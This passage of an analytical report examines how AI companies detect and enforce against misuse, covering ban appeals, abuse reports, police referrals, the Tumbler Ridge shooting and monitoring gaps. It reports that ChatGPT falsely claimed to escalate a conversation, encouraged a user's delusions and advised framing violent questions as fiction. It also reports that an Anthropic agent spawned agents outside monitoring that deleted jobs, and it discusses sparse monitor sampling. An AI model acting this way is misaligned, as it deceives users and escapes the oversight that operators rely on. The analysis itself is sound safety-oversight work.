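The true figure is probably between these two limits, since innocent users have more reason to appeal than guilty ones, but some innocent users will give up or open a new account. It could also fall outside them, because Anthropic may reject justified appeals and may give some rule-breakers a second chance. The appeals also do not match the bans exactly, because some appeals must concern bans from before January and some users banned in June will have appealed in July.

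The overall reversal rate also depends on the mix of banned accounts. If 10 million of the bans were on accounts that scripts had opened in bulk and whose owners never appealed, all 42,000 reversals would come from the other 1.4 million bans, a reversal rate of 3%. Assuming the reversals corrected real mistakes, the chance that an ordinary user's ban was a mistake would then be at least eight times the overall reversal rate.

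None of these percentages is a false-positive rate, because calculating one requires the number of harmless accounts. Comparing them with social media figures is also risky. Platforms in the EU reversed about 30% of the decisions users challenged, nearly three times Anthropic's rate, but a low reversal rate can mean either that a company makes few mistakes or that it rejects too many valid appeals.

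Anthropic could estimate how often its bans are mistaken with little effort, because bans are easy to sample, unlike misses in unflagged traffic. If experienced reviewers re-examined a random 1,000 bans and found 30 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 4%. At three minutes per ban, the review would take 50 hours. Separate samples for each ban reason and for automated and human decisions would be more useful.

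People could also review every appeal. At three minutes each, the roughly 2,200 appeals a day would occupy 16 people. Anthropic does not say whether a person does these reviews.

### Reports of child abuse material

Anthropic's figures on child abuse are more detailed because they show how it found the material. Of its 15,079 reports to NCMEC, 12,614 came from hash matches with known files. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for new material, and 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254.

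Known files account for 84% of the reports but may make up a smaller share of the abuse material that users upload, because the classifier can miss new images. Nobody outside the company knows how often it does. If it caught only one in four, users would have uploaded about 8,100 reportable new items rather than the 2,018 reported, assuming one item per report. A better classifier could therefore increase the number of reports and make the problem look worse, even though the company was dealing with it better.

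OpenAI sent more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic, covering 126,226 pieces of content. These figures do not show how many offenders it caught, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or content, and the total includes supplementary reports, as it explained in its child-safety report for the first half of 2025.

The gap between the companies is also poor evidence that ChatGPT users are more likely to break the law. OpenAI reports attempts to generate abuse material as well as uploads, and the companies have different numbers of users. A company that searches more thoroughly will report more. A useful comparison would need at least the number of distinct users reported and the number of images each company checked.

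### OpenAI's police referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or just over two a day. As Rijo notes, the company did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also gave no number of users or conversations for comparison.

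ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by the Observer newspaper. If ChatGPT still had that many users during the quarter, OpenAI made roughly one referral for every four million. This rate measures how often OpenAI contacts the police. The number of users who plan violence could be much higher, because detectors never flag some of them and reviewers dismiss others, or lower, because some people OpenAI refers would never have hurt anyone.

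OpenAI also said that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". In support, it linked to news reports on two cases, the Brazilian farmer who denies the accusation and a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Two cases out of more than 200 are too few to show what usually happens after a referral, especially since OpenAI chose them. Even a complete list of arrests would leave some doubt, because nobody can observe whether an attack would have happened if the police had not stepped in. It would still help to know how often officers found a weapon, already knew about the person, or concluded there was no danger.

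The next figure will also be hard to interpret. If referrals doubled, the cause could be more users, more threats, better detectors or a lower threshold for contacting the police. OpenAI could help readers rule out some of these causes by publishing how many cases its investigators considered. For example, if they referred 200 of 1,000 cases in one period and 400 of 2,000 in the next, the increase would probably come from having more cases to consider. If they instead referred 400 of 1,000 in the second period, they would probably have lowered the threshold or received more serious cases.

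Government requests for data go from the authorities to the company, the opposite direction from referrals. OpenAI received 794 requests in the first half of 2026, more than two and a half times the 309 it received in the second half of 2025. Of the 794, 620 were for information other than content, 146 were for content and 28 were emergency requests. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests, 62 of 75 content requests and one of 10 emergency requests. Police who receive a referral may then request the rest of the user's data, so adding requests to referrals could count the same case twice.

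OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will describe how the company detects, investigates and responds to violence and similar problems, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". According to Rijo, OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular figure, such as referrals by country or the number of bans. The report could be much more informative than the October announcement, or only slightly more.

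New safeguards will add to what the report needs to count. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A crime novelist could well trigger such a rule. The number of chats ended would be a poor measure of the rule's accuracy, but people could check a random sample of those chats to see how often it stopped a harmless conversation.

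### Review teams and delays

There is little public information about how many people review flagged cases at AI companies or how long those cases wait. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" reviewing millions of ChatGPT messages and unable to keep up.

Delays in human review are plausible, given the amount of text. At ten seconds per message, a million messages take almost 2,800 hours to read, or about four 35-hour weeks for a team of 20. OpenAI says that trained staff review flags in context, which could be true even if they do so late. OpenAI would have to publish the size of the team, the number of waiting cases and the time from flag to decision to show whether reviews are delayed.

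A company should report delays separately for each kind of harm, including the longest delays, because a single average waiting time can mislead. If 95% of cases were spam that waited two days and 5% were threats that waited an hour, the average would be about 46 hours, which would seem alarming for a service that deals with planned violence. It would be worse if the spam waited an hour and the threats waited two days, because the average would be under four hours and would hide the delay in reviewing threats.

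Headcounts need similar care, because not everyone who reads ChatGPT conversations is looking for misuse. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe people who read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. This work raises some of the same privacy concerns as misuse review, because the prompts can contain sensitive personal information. But including these readers in a headcount would overstate how many people are available to handle flags.

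A team's workload also depends on what the company looks for, so a team can keep up with its queue because nobody has built a detector for a common problem. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

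In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, or 0.07%, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are signs of distress rather than misuse, but a new review category of this size could quickly overwhelm reviewers. Spending three minutes on each user would take 28,000 hours a week, enough work for 800 full-time staff. OpenAI has said that the estimate may change significantly, and the Pulitzer Center reports that the company has not disclosed its definition or its detection method. Members of OpenAI's wellbeing council do not know how it arrived at the figure. Because the rate is so low, a small increase in the detector's false-positive rate could double the estimate.

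User reports are another possible source of delay. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful content and got no response to 19. With so few reports, the true response rate could be as high as 25%. Someone may also have read a report without answering it, but a user who gets no response can't tell whether a person saw the report.

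Some users may believe they have filed a report when they have not. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), by a former OpenAI researcher, analyses the conversations of Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged for almost a month. When Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. A chatbot's description of its company's review process is therefore not evidence of how that process works.

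### What threat reports can show

Both companies also publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from scams and surveillance to biological misuse. Anthropic says these are its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

Such cases can show that a kind of misuse exists and how it works. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations. It used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. One well-documented case is enough to prove that attackers do this, and a company can use the details to build detectors or planted tests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026)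 describes a more everyday case, in which scammers used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages that sounded more like a native speaker's.

The September report also gives some indication of how quickly attackers work. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's API keys, the credentials that let software use an AI service, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another operation, attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A reviewer who reached that case two days after it began would have been too late to prevent the theft.

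Detection may not have taken three weeks, because Anthropic may have noticed the activity earlier and watched it to identify the attackers, or the victim may have cancelled the key. Readers could measure the delay only if the company gave the dates of the first harmful request, the first flag, the first human review and the ban. The stolen key also complicates a ban, because the account belongs to the victim.

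The reports are much weaker evidence of how well detection works overall, because a case appears in one only if the company found it and considered it interesting enough to publish. Attackers who make mistakes may be easier to find. One of the suspected ShinyHunters operators, for instance, had exposed the address of a server and several access tokens. If careful attackers escape notice more often, the published cases will make attackers look more careless than they are on average.

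Case counts are hard to interpret. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. That pace could rise because misuse was growing, because OpenAI had hired more investigators, or because it had started to count smaller networks. "Disrupted" is also a vague measure of success, since a banned group can open new accounts or switch to another company's model. The number of groups OpenAI found again within, say, three months would be more informative.

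The absence of cases is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The only misuse case in the report that involved either group of models was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's outputs. The safeguards may well have worked, but attackers may also have preferred models with weaker safeguards, or misused Fable and Mythos without being flagged.

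Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Because these releases now depend on better filters, it matters how Anthropic measures the improvement. Outsiders would need the filters' recall and false-positive rates before and after the change, measured on attacks that the developers had not used to build the filters. A fall in published cases or a rise in bans would be a poor test.

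## A flagged account that was reviewed but not reported

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old woman killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence, after its staff debated whether to tell the police.

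### The decision in June 2025

The main primary source is a letter that OpenAI sent to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. In it, Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that people then reviewed it. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account, but "based on what we could see at that time" it did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

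A few days before the letter, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported a disagreement among staff, which the letter does not mention. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the *Journal*'s account. The user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed them. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it.

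Who made that decision is disputed. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended reporting the account. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s coverage, the province bases this allegation on whistleblowers' statements to the *Journal*.

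The June conversations are not officially public. In September 2026 the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were parts of the user's chats, without disclosing its sources. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine reported that OpenAI closed one account because the user had asked about mass killings at a famous real shopping mall. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, so the report should be treated with some caution. If it is accurate, the user had named a possible target, and OpenAI's finding of no credible planning is harder to defend. But because the mall was famous and presumably far from her home, the scenario could also have looked like a fantasy.

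### The second account

OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but this user got past it. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police. According to *Mother Jones*'s September report, when she used that account, ChatGPT advised her to present her questions as fiction and then answered them. A reviewer might have found them as hard to judge as the crime novelist's questions about sedatives, but no reviewer is known to have seen the account before the attack.

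OpenAI found the account once it had a name, so it probably already held information linking the account to her. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, matching names automatically would produce many errors. Checking new accounts only against users banned for violence, and having a person confirm each match, would be more practical. O'Leary promised a similar system that prioritizes finding the highest-risk offenders.

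The second account also shows a weakness of banning a user without reporting them. After the ban, the company can no longer see what the user is planning, and nobody else takes over the monitoring. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones (2026) in April that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk, since the person could use another chatbot. A threat assessment specialist, who judges whether people showing warning signs will become violent, said that such people often get around a ban and carry on. This user opened the second account with the same company.

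### Which stage failed

In the policy brief *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes write that OpenAI's systems flagged the first account's conversations several times in June 2025. A lower threshold for flags would therefore have made no difference at that point. It might have helped with the second account, but OpenAI has not said whether a detector flagged that one.

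Human review also worked at least partly, since staff read the material, found a violation and recognised a possible danger. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were short of time or deferred to the software, so more reviewers would probably not have changed the outcome. Reviewers with different training, such as the behavioural experts OpenAI now consults, might have changed it.

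The decisive failure came at the referral stage. The rule may have been so strict that even a careful reader of the conversations had to reject a report, or it may have allowed a report and managers applied it badly. The disagreement among staff is compatible with both explanations. OpenAI's remedy, a broader rule, addresses the first. If the second is right, managers could still overrule their staff under the new rule, and letting a trained reviewer make a referral without a manager's approval would help more.

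OpenAI also failed to recognise the user when they returned. Noticing a second account in the name of someone banned for violence would have given it another chance to call the police, with more evidence than it had in June.

### The old and new referral criteria

OpenAI has described its threshold in several ways:

| Date of the rule | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | "Credible and imminent planning" | O'Leary's letter, February 2026 |
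| June 2025 | "Credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" | A spokeswoman, quoted by the *Journal* |
| August 2025 | "Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | OpenAI's published policy |
| February 2026 | "Potential risk of imminent violence", even if the user does not discuss target, means and timing | O'Leary's letter |
| April 2026 | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others", with the same allowance for missing details | OpenAI's published policy |

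The first two versions describe the same decision but differ in substance. A user can pose a risk without having a plan, so a test of "planning" would exclude more cases than a test of "risk". The revised criteria use the test of risk.

The word "imminent" appears in every version of the rule. The attack came about eight months after the ban, and in ordinary usage a risk of violence eight months away is not imminent. Yet O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if the company discovered it today. Either the conversations suggested more urgency than OpenAI acknowledged at first, or its reviewers now accept much weaker signs of urgency. Readers cannot tell which from the published rule, so they don't know what kinds of conversation would now lead to a call to the police.

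It is also unclear when the rule changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer questions about the exact date. If the criteria changed before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence but not reported, and it says this one would have qualified. The letter does not mention such a check, which would have taken fairly little work because the company needed to re-examine only the cases its reviewers had already escalated.

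### A Florida case that OpenAI did report

In May 2026 OpenAI made an emergency report to the FBI about a 25-year-old man in Palm Beach County, Florida. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), a *Washington Post* article, describes the case based on a police affidavit. Since March the man had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend, and had described how he would wait by her car after volleyball practice. The FBI told the local police, who used the information to identify the woman and learned that he had been sending her anonymous messages since the break-up.

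The man pleaded guilty on 13 August to written threats to kill, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device, according to court records described in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026). The judge sentenced him to eight years of probation and withheld adjudication, which means the man has no formal conviction. He must wear a GPS monitor for two years, have a mental health evaluation, and stay away from weapons and from the woman.

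This case had almost everything that was missing, or at least not public, in the other:

| | Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Florida, March to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Scenarios of gun violence over several days | Repeated statements of intent over about two months |
| Target | A famous mall, according to anonymous sources | A former girlfriend, whose schedule he said he was tracking |
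| Weapons | Guns, but no known claim to own any | A rifle, a pistol and a shotgun he said he had bought |
| Timing | None made public | Before the end of the month |
| Evidence outside ChatGPT | Earlier contact with police and violent material online | Threatening messages to the woman |
| OpenAI's decision | Ban without a report | Emergency report to the FBI |

CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* quotes the statements about weapons and timing from the arrest warrant. Because the case involved a target, means and a time, it would almost certainly have met the old criteria too. It is therefore evidence that a referral can help to stop a stalker, but not evidence for a lower threshold. It is also unclear whether the report prevented a killing. Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* reports that the man's lawyer said he owned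 no guns and had been through a mental health episode. The stalking was still real, and the arrest may have made the woman safer even if he would never have shot her.

A deputy who reviewed the two months of logs saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning, not vague outbursts. But Berrien quotes the *Palm Beach Post* as reporting that the logs contained the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The lawyer in the Brazilian referral complained of the same omission. If OpenAI usually omits the replies, police cannot tell whether a user volunteered a detail or was answering a question from the chatbot. A volunteered detail would usually be stronger evidence of intent.

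### Apology, lawsuits and Canada's response

In April 2026 Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and 30 more plaintiffs sued in early September, bringing the total to 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports. Eby said the new plaintiffs sued because OpenAI had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

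On 18 September OpenAI asked the US court to dismiss the victims' suits. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. This argument concerns where to hold the trial, not whether OpenAI was negligent, though OpenAI may later use the same points to argue that others had more chances to prevent the attack. Three days later the province filed its own suit in San Francisco. The province is seeking damages, including for a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

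The lawsuits are harder to win because the law did not clearly require a report. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that US and Canadian law allow companies to disclose user data in an emergency but do not oblige them to. The EU's Digital Services Act does require large platforms to inform the authorities of serious threats to life. A court could still find OpenAI negligent without such a statute, and the victims' families argue that it was.

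Canada's federal ministers summoned OpenAI in February and said afterwards that they were disappointed. The company then promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds its detectors use for violence. Eby wanted more and called for a national minimum threshold for reports, arguing that companies face no apparent consequences if they miss their own thresholds. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, preferred to hear from OpenAI before turning to legislation.

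The pressure increased after *Mother Jones* published the chats. On 25 September British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make it easier to hold AI companies accountable. Solomon called the account "horrifying" but would not discuss the details during the police investigation. A change to criminal law would mainly affect what a chatbot may tell a user, and would not by itself determine when a company has to report a user.

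### Arguments over a lower threshold

The main argument for reporting more users is that a company sees only what someone types, while the police can combine it with other information. In Tumbler Ridge, police had gone to the user's home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs. At one point they had also taken guns from the house and later returned them, though she used other guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalised involuntarily. One of five threat assessment leaders *Mother Jones* interviewed said that organisations often document a concern and then talk themselves out of reporting it for fear of being wrong. A report can lead to a conversation with the family or to treatment instead of an arrest.

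The same history gives reason to doubt that a report would have prevented the attack. The authorities already knew about several warning signs. To prevent the attack, they would have had to act effectively on one more and stay alert for eight months. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told *Mother Jones* that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often responded badly to reports. He still thinks AI companies should be liable when their products encourage people to do harm.

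A wrongful report can cause harm. One reason OpenAI gave for caution was the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes users and their families. Van Dort adds that police can startle people and escalate a situation that was not dangerous. A report also exposes far more than a single threat, because people tell chatbots about their health, families and fears. Michael Price, a defence lawyer quoted by Waldvogel and De Vynck, compares chat logs to a "window into the soul".

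Some people may also stop asking for help if they fear being reported. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private. But suicidal thoughts are a core factor in many mass shootings, according to *Mother Jones*, so the users who most need to talk partly overlap with those who might hurt others. A man with violent thoughts who expects a police visit may say nothing, or move to a service that nobody monitors. The chatbot then could not direct him to a crisis line, and the company would lose its chance to notice a plan. This effect seems plausible, but its size is unknown, and the Florida man kept describing his plans for two months, apparently without worrying about who might read them.

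Altman has argued that the law should protect conversations with AI much as it protects conversations with doctors and lawyers. Such protection would not necessarily rule out reports, since therapists in California, for example, have a duty to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten.

The effect on police of reporting more users depends on how many of the additional users are harmless. Suppose that OpenAI's investigators consider 5,000 users in a quarter, 10 of whom will attack someone. Under a strict rule, they refer 200 users to police (roughly the number OpenAI announced for the third quarter of 2026), including 5 of the future attackers. Under a looser rule, they refer 2,000, including 8 of the future attackers. The share of reports that concern a future attacker falls from 2.5% to 0.4%. For each additional attacker reported, police have to look into 600 extra reports, which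 takes 6,000 hours at ten hours per report, and they still have to recognise the right person and find a lawful way to stop them.

These numbers are invented, but the CyberTipline had a similar problem, with officers unable to tell which of thousands of similar reports concerned an active abuser. A looser rule could therefore delay the response to even the clearest threats. Police could limit this by handling reports in two tiers, so that a case like the one in Florida gets an immediate response and a vaguer one gets a check against existing records. For the Tumbler Ridge user, such a check might have been enough to alert police to the danger.

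Van Dort proposes requiring companies to send threats that their algorithms flag to a tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police. This would give all companies the same threshold, as Eby wants, and remove their incentive to avoid embarrassing reports. But if companies forwarded flags before reviewing them, the experts would have to review every flag, and almost all would be false alarms. The tipline would be more workable if companies sent only cases that their own reviewers could not dismiss. Van Dort acknowledges that even a legal duty might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent.

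### Judging the rule from one case

The public knows that OpenAI banned this user and decided not to report her only because she went on to kill people. OpenAI's decisions not to report other users it banned have presumably stayed private. This is another form of selective labels, in which the outcome determines which decisions outsiders can examine.

The case shows that the old rule, as OpenAI applied it, could miss a future killer. It doesn't show how often, because the number of similar cases isn't available. One attack is what one would expect if OpenAI had declined to report 1,000 users who each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, or 50 users who each had a 1 in 50 chance. Reporting all 1,000 users would send police to 999 people who were not going to kill anyone, but hardly anyone would defend not reporting users with a 1 in 50 chance of killing someone.

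Hindsight also affects how people judge the decision itself, because conversations about guns look much more ominous to someone who knows what followed. This applies to OpenAI, which says it would now report the account, as much as to its critics. The employees who wanted to call the police are better evidence that the danger was visible, because they said so at the time, in June 2025. But their judgement is hard to weigh without knowing how often staff had urged a report in cases that came to nothing.

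OpenAI could test its new rule by mixing the June 2025 Tumbler Ridge conversations with 200 other cases that it had considered and not reported. Outside experts would apply the new criteria to all of them without knowing what any of the users later did. OpenAI would need to alter details in the Tumbler Ridge file, since the experts might otherwise recognise it. If they referred it and five others, the new rule would add little to the work of the police. If they referred it and 150 others, keeping OpenAI's promise to report such an account would mean making far more reports. If they did not refer it, the new rule would not be enough to fix what went wrong.

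## Cases in which no flag reached a reviewer

OpenAI's reviewers read conversations from the Tumbler Ridge user's first account, but apparently never saw her second account before the attack. Some misuse doesn't reach reviewers because a detector scores it too low, and misuse spread over many requests can look harmless message by message. In other cases a more accurate detector would not have helped, because the detector was not running, the company was not looking for the problem, or privacy rules kept reviewers from reading the conversation. Companies and journalists have described an example of each. These examples don't establish how common such failures are, since others may never have come to light.

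### Eleven months without a biological weapons detector

Anthropic uses outside firms whose contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms these contractors used. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August in its *Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it in detail.

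The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of anything the classifiers would have flagged. If it had turned off only the blocking, contractors could still have received dangerous answers, but reviewers would have received the flags and could have noticed the problem.

The outside firms did their own vetting of contractors, and many had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic concedes that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these firms, for instance in red-teaming (trying to get forbidden answers out of a model).

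Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could check them afterwards. It used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to read every message people had sent on the platforms and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 transcripts as high-risk.

| Origin of the high-risk transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
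| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful contained information that could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

The check is weakest for the red-teamers. An attacker who had taken a red-teaming job would have left transcripts much like those of honest colleagues, and staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. If a random sample of 30 contains no misuse, up to about 35 of the 378 could still contain some, at 95% confidence. Reading the other 348 at five minutes each would have taken 29 hours.

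Sonnet 5 may also have missed dangerous conversations. The red-teaming could help measure how often, because its attempts work like planted cases. If the red-teamers had made 400 serious attempts and Sonnet 5 flagged 378 of them, its recall on such attempts would be about 95%. Anthropic would need to know the number of attempts to calculate this, and recall could be different for real attackers, who may phrase their requests differently.

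Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees that long interactions are probably more dangerous, but argues that someone may be stuck on only one or two specific problems that a single conversation could solve. The contractor transcripts cannot resolve this disagreement, but they contain no clear misuse, which is mildly reassuring on either view.

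Anthropic seems more worried about what else it has overlooked. It wrote that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its previous risk report, in February, did not cover the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low.

A simple alarm that went off when no flags arrived could have revealed the gap within days. The contractors generated about 400,000 exchanges a day, so if the classifiers had wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, reviewers would have received about 400 false alarms a day from these platforms. Several days with no flags at all would have been a clear sign that the classifiers were not running.

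*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on the blog yage.ai, recommends testing the detector more directly, by sending it known violations at regular intervals and treating it as broken if one gets through. It also recommends separating logging from blocking so that one setting cannot turn off both. Regular tests would have worked here only if Anthropic had sent them through the contractor platforms, and a company that leaves a route out of its risk assessment may well leave it out of its tests too.

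Other safeguards at Anthropic have also failed without anyone noticing at first. A filter that should have kept certain transcripts out of its training data was misconfigured for several model generations before anyone noticed. In another incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use. The agent started further agents outside the monitoring system, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic learned of the incident because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

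Misuse can also go unflagged because a detector checks too little of the traffic. When Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models, it checks only 0.2% of certain kinds of requests in which the model uses tools. Someone who misused a model in a single request of this kind would have a 99.8% chance of not being checked. Even with 500 such requests, there would be a 37% chance that the monitor examined none of them, and any request it did examine might look harmless on its own. Some sampling is unavoidable when the monitor is a large model, but a company that reports a low number of flags should also report the share of traffic it checked.

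### A problem nobody was searching for

Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times* that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Distress is not misuse, but misuse can go undetected for the same reason, since a detector for one problem will usually miss another.

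None of the usual measures would have revealed the omission. A fraud detector's precision and recall measure only how well it detects fraud, so neither changes with the number of users who are losing touch with reality.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of the first signs was a wave of emails that Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives received in March 2025. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and that it was explaining the mysteries of the universe. They were enthusiastic, so they were unlikely to use a form for reporting harmful content, and somebody had to recognise that their enthusiasm was itself the problem.

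In 2024, OpenAI's new, more humanlike voice mode prompted its safety researchers to study how ChatGPT affected users' emotional wellbeing. With a team at MIT, they analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Voice mode made no difference, but the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. Even so, the study found a group worth watching that no detector was flagging.

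A company can learn about a problem and still not search for it. After this finding, the safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

Reading a random sample of conversations might have revealed the problem earlier. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the rate was similar in early 2025, a random sample of 10,000 users would have included about seven of them, far more than it would have included for most kinds of serious misuse. But the readers would have needed instructions to note anything worrying, because readers who only checked whether a conversation broke a rule could have marked all seven users' conversations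 as harmless.

### Flags without the conversation

Some businesses arrange for an AI company not to store their prompts or the model's replies after it processes a request. This is called *zero data retention*. OpenAI offers it to approved customers who connect their own software to its models. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the arrangement keeps customer content out of the company's abuse-monitoring logs. Automated detectors can still check each request as it comes in, but reviewers cannot read the content afterwards.

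Until recently, these detectors could examine only one interaction at a time. Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026, also looks for patterns across related interactions. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), these patterns include a user repeatedly probing the safeguards, several accounts working together, and an agent continuing after someone has told it to stop.

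The customer's content stays on computers that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems analyse the content in either case. If they find a possible risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. OpenAI uses the category and severity to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can investigate the alert in its own systems. It can also share the relevant content with OpenAI if it wants to appeal or help with an investigation.

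The one exception is images that a detector flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images and has people review them because it must report such material.

The new system should catch more misuse than ordinary zero data retention, because it can detect patterns that span several requests. But its reviewers lack most of the information that ordinary human reviewers use to judge a case. Suppose a publisher offers its authors a writing tool built on OpenAI's models, and a novelist uses it to ask about sedatives and autopsies. OpenAI's staff might see only "violence, high severity". They could not tell the novelist from someone planning a murder, because the manuscript that explains the questions is on the publisher's computers.

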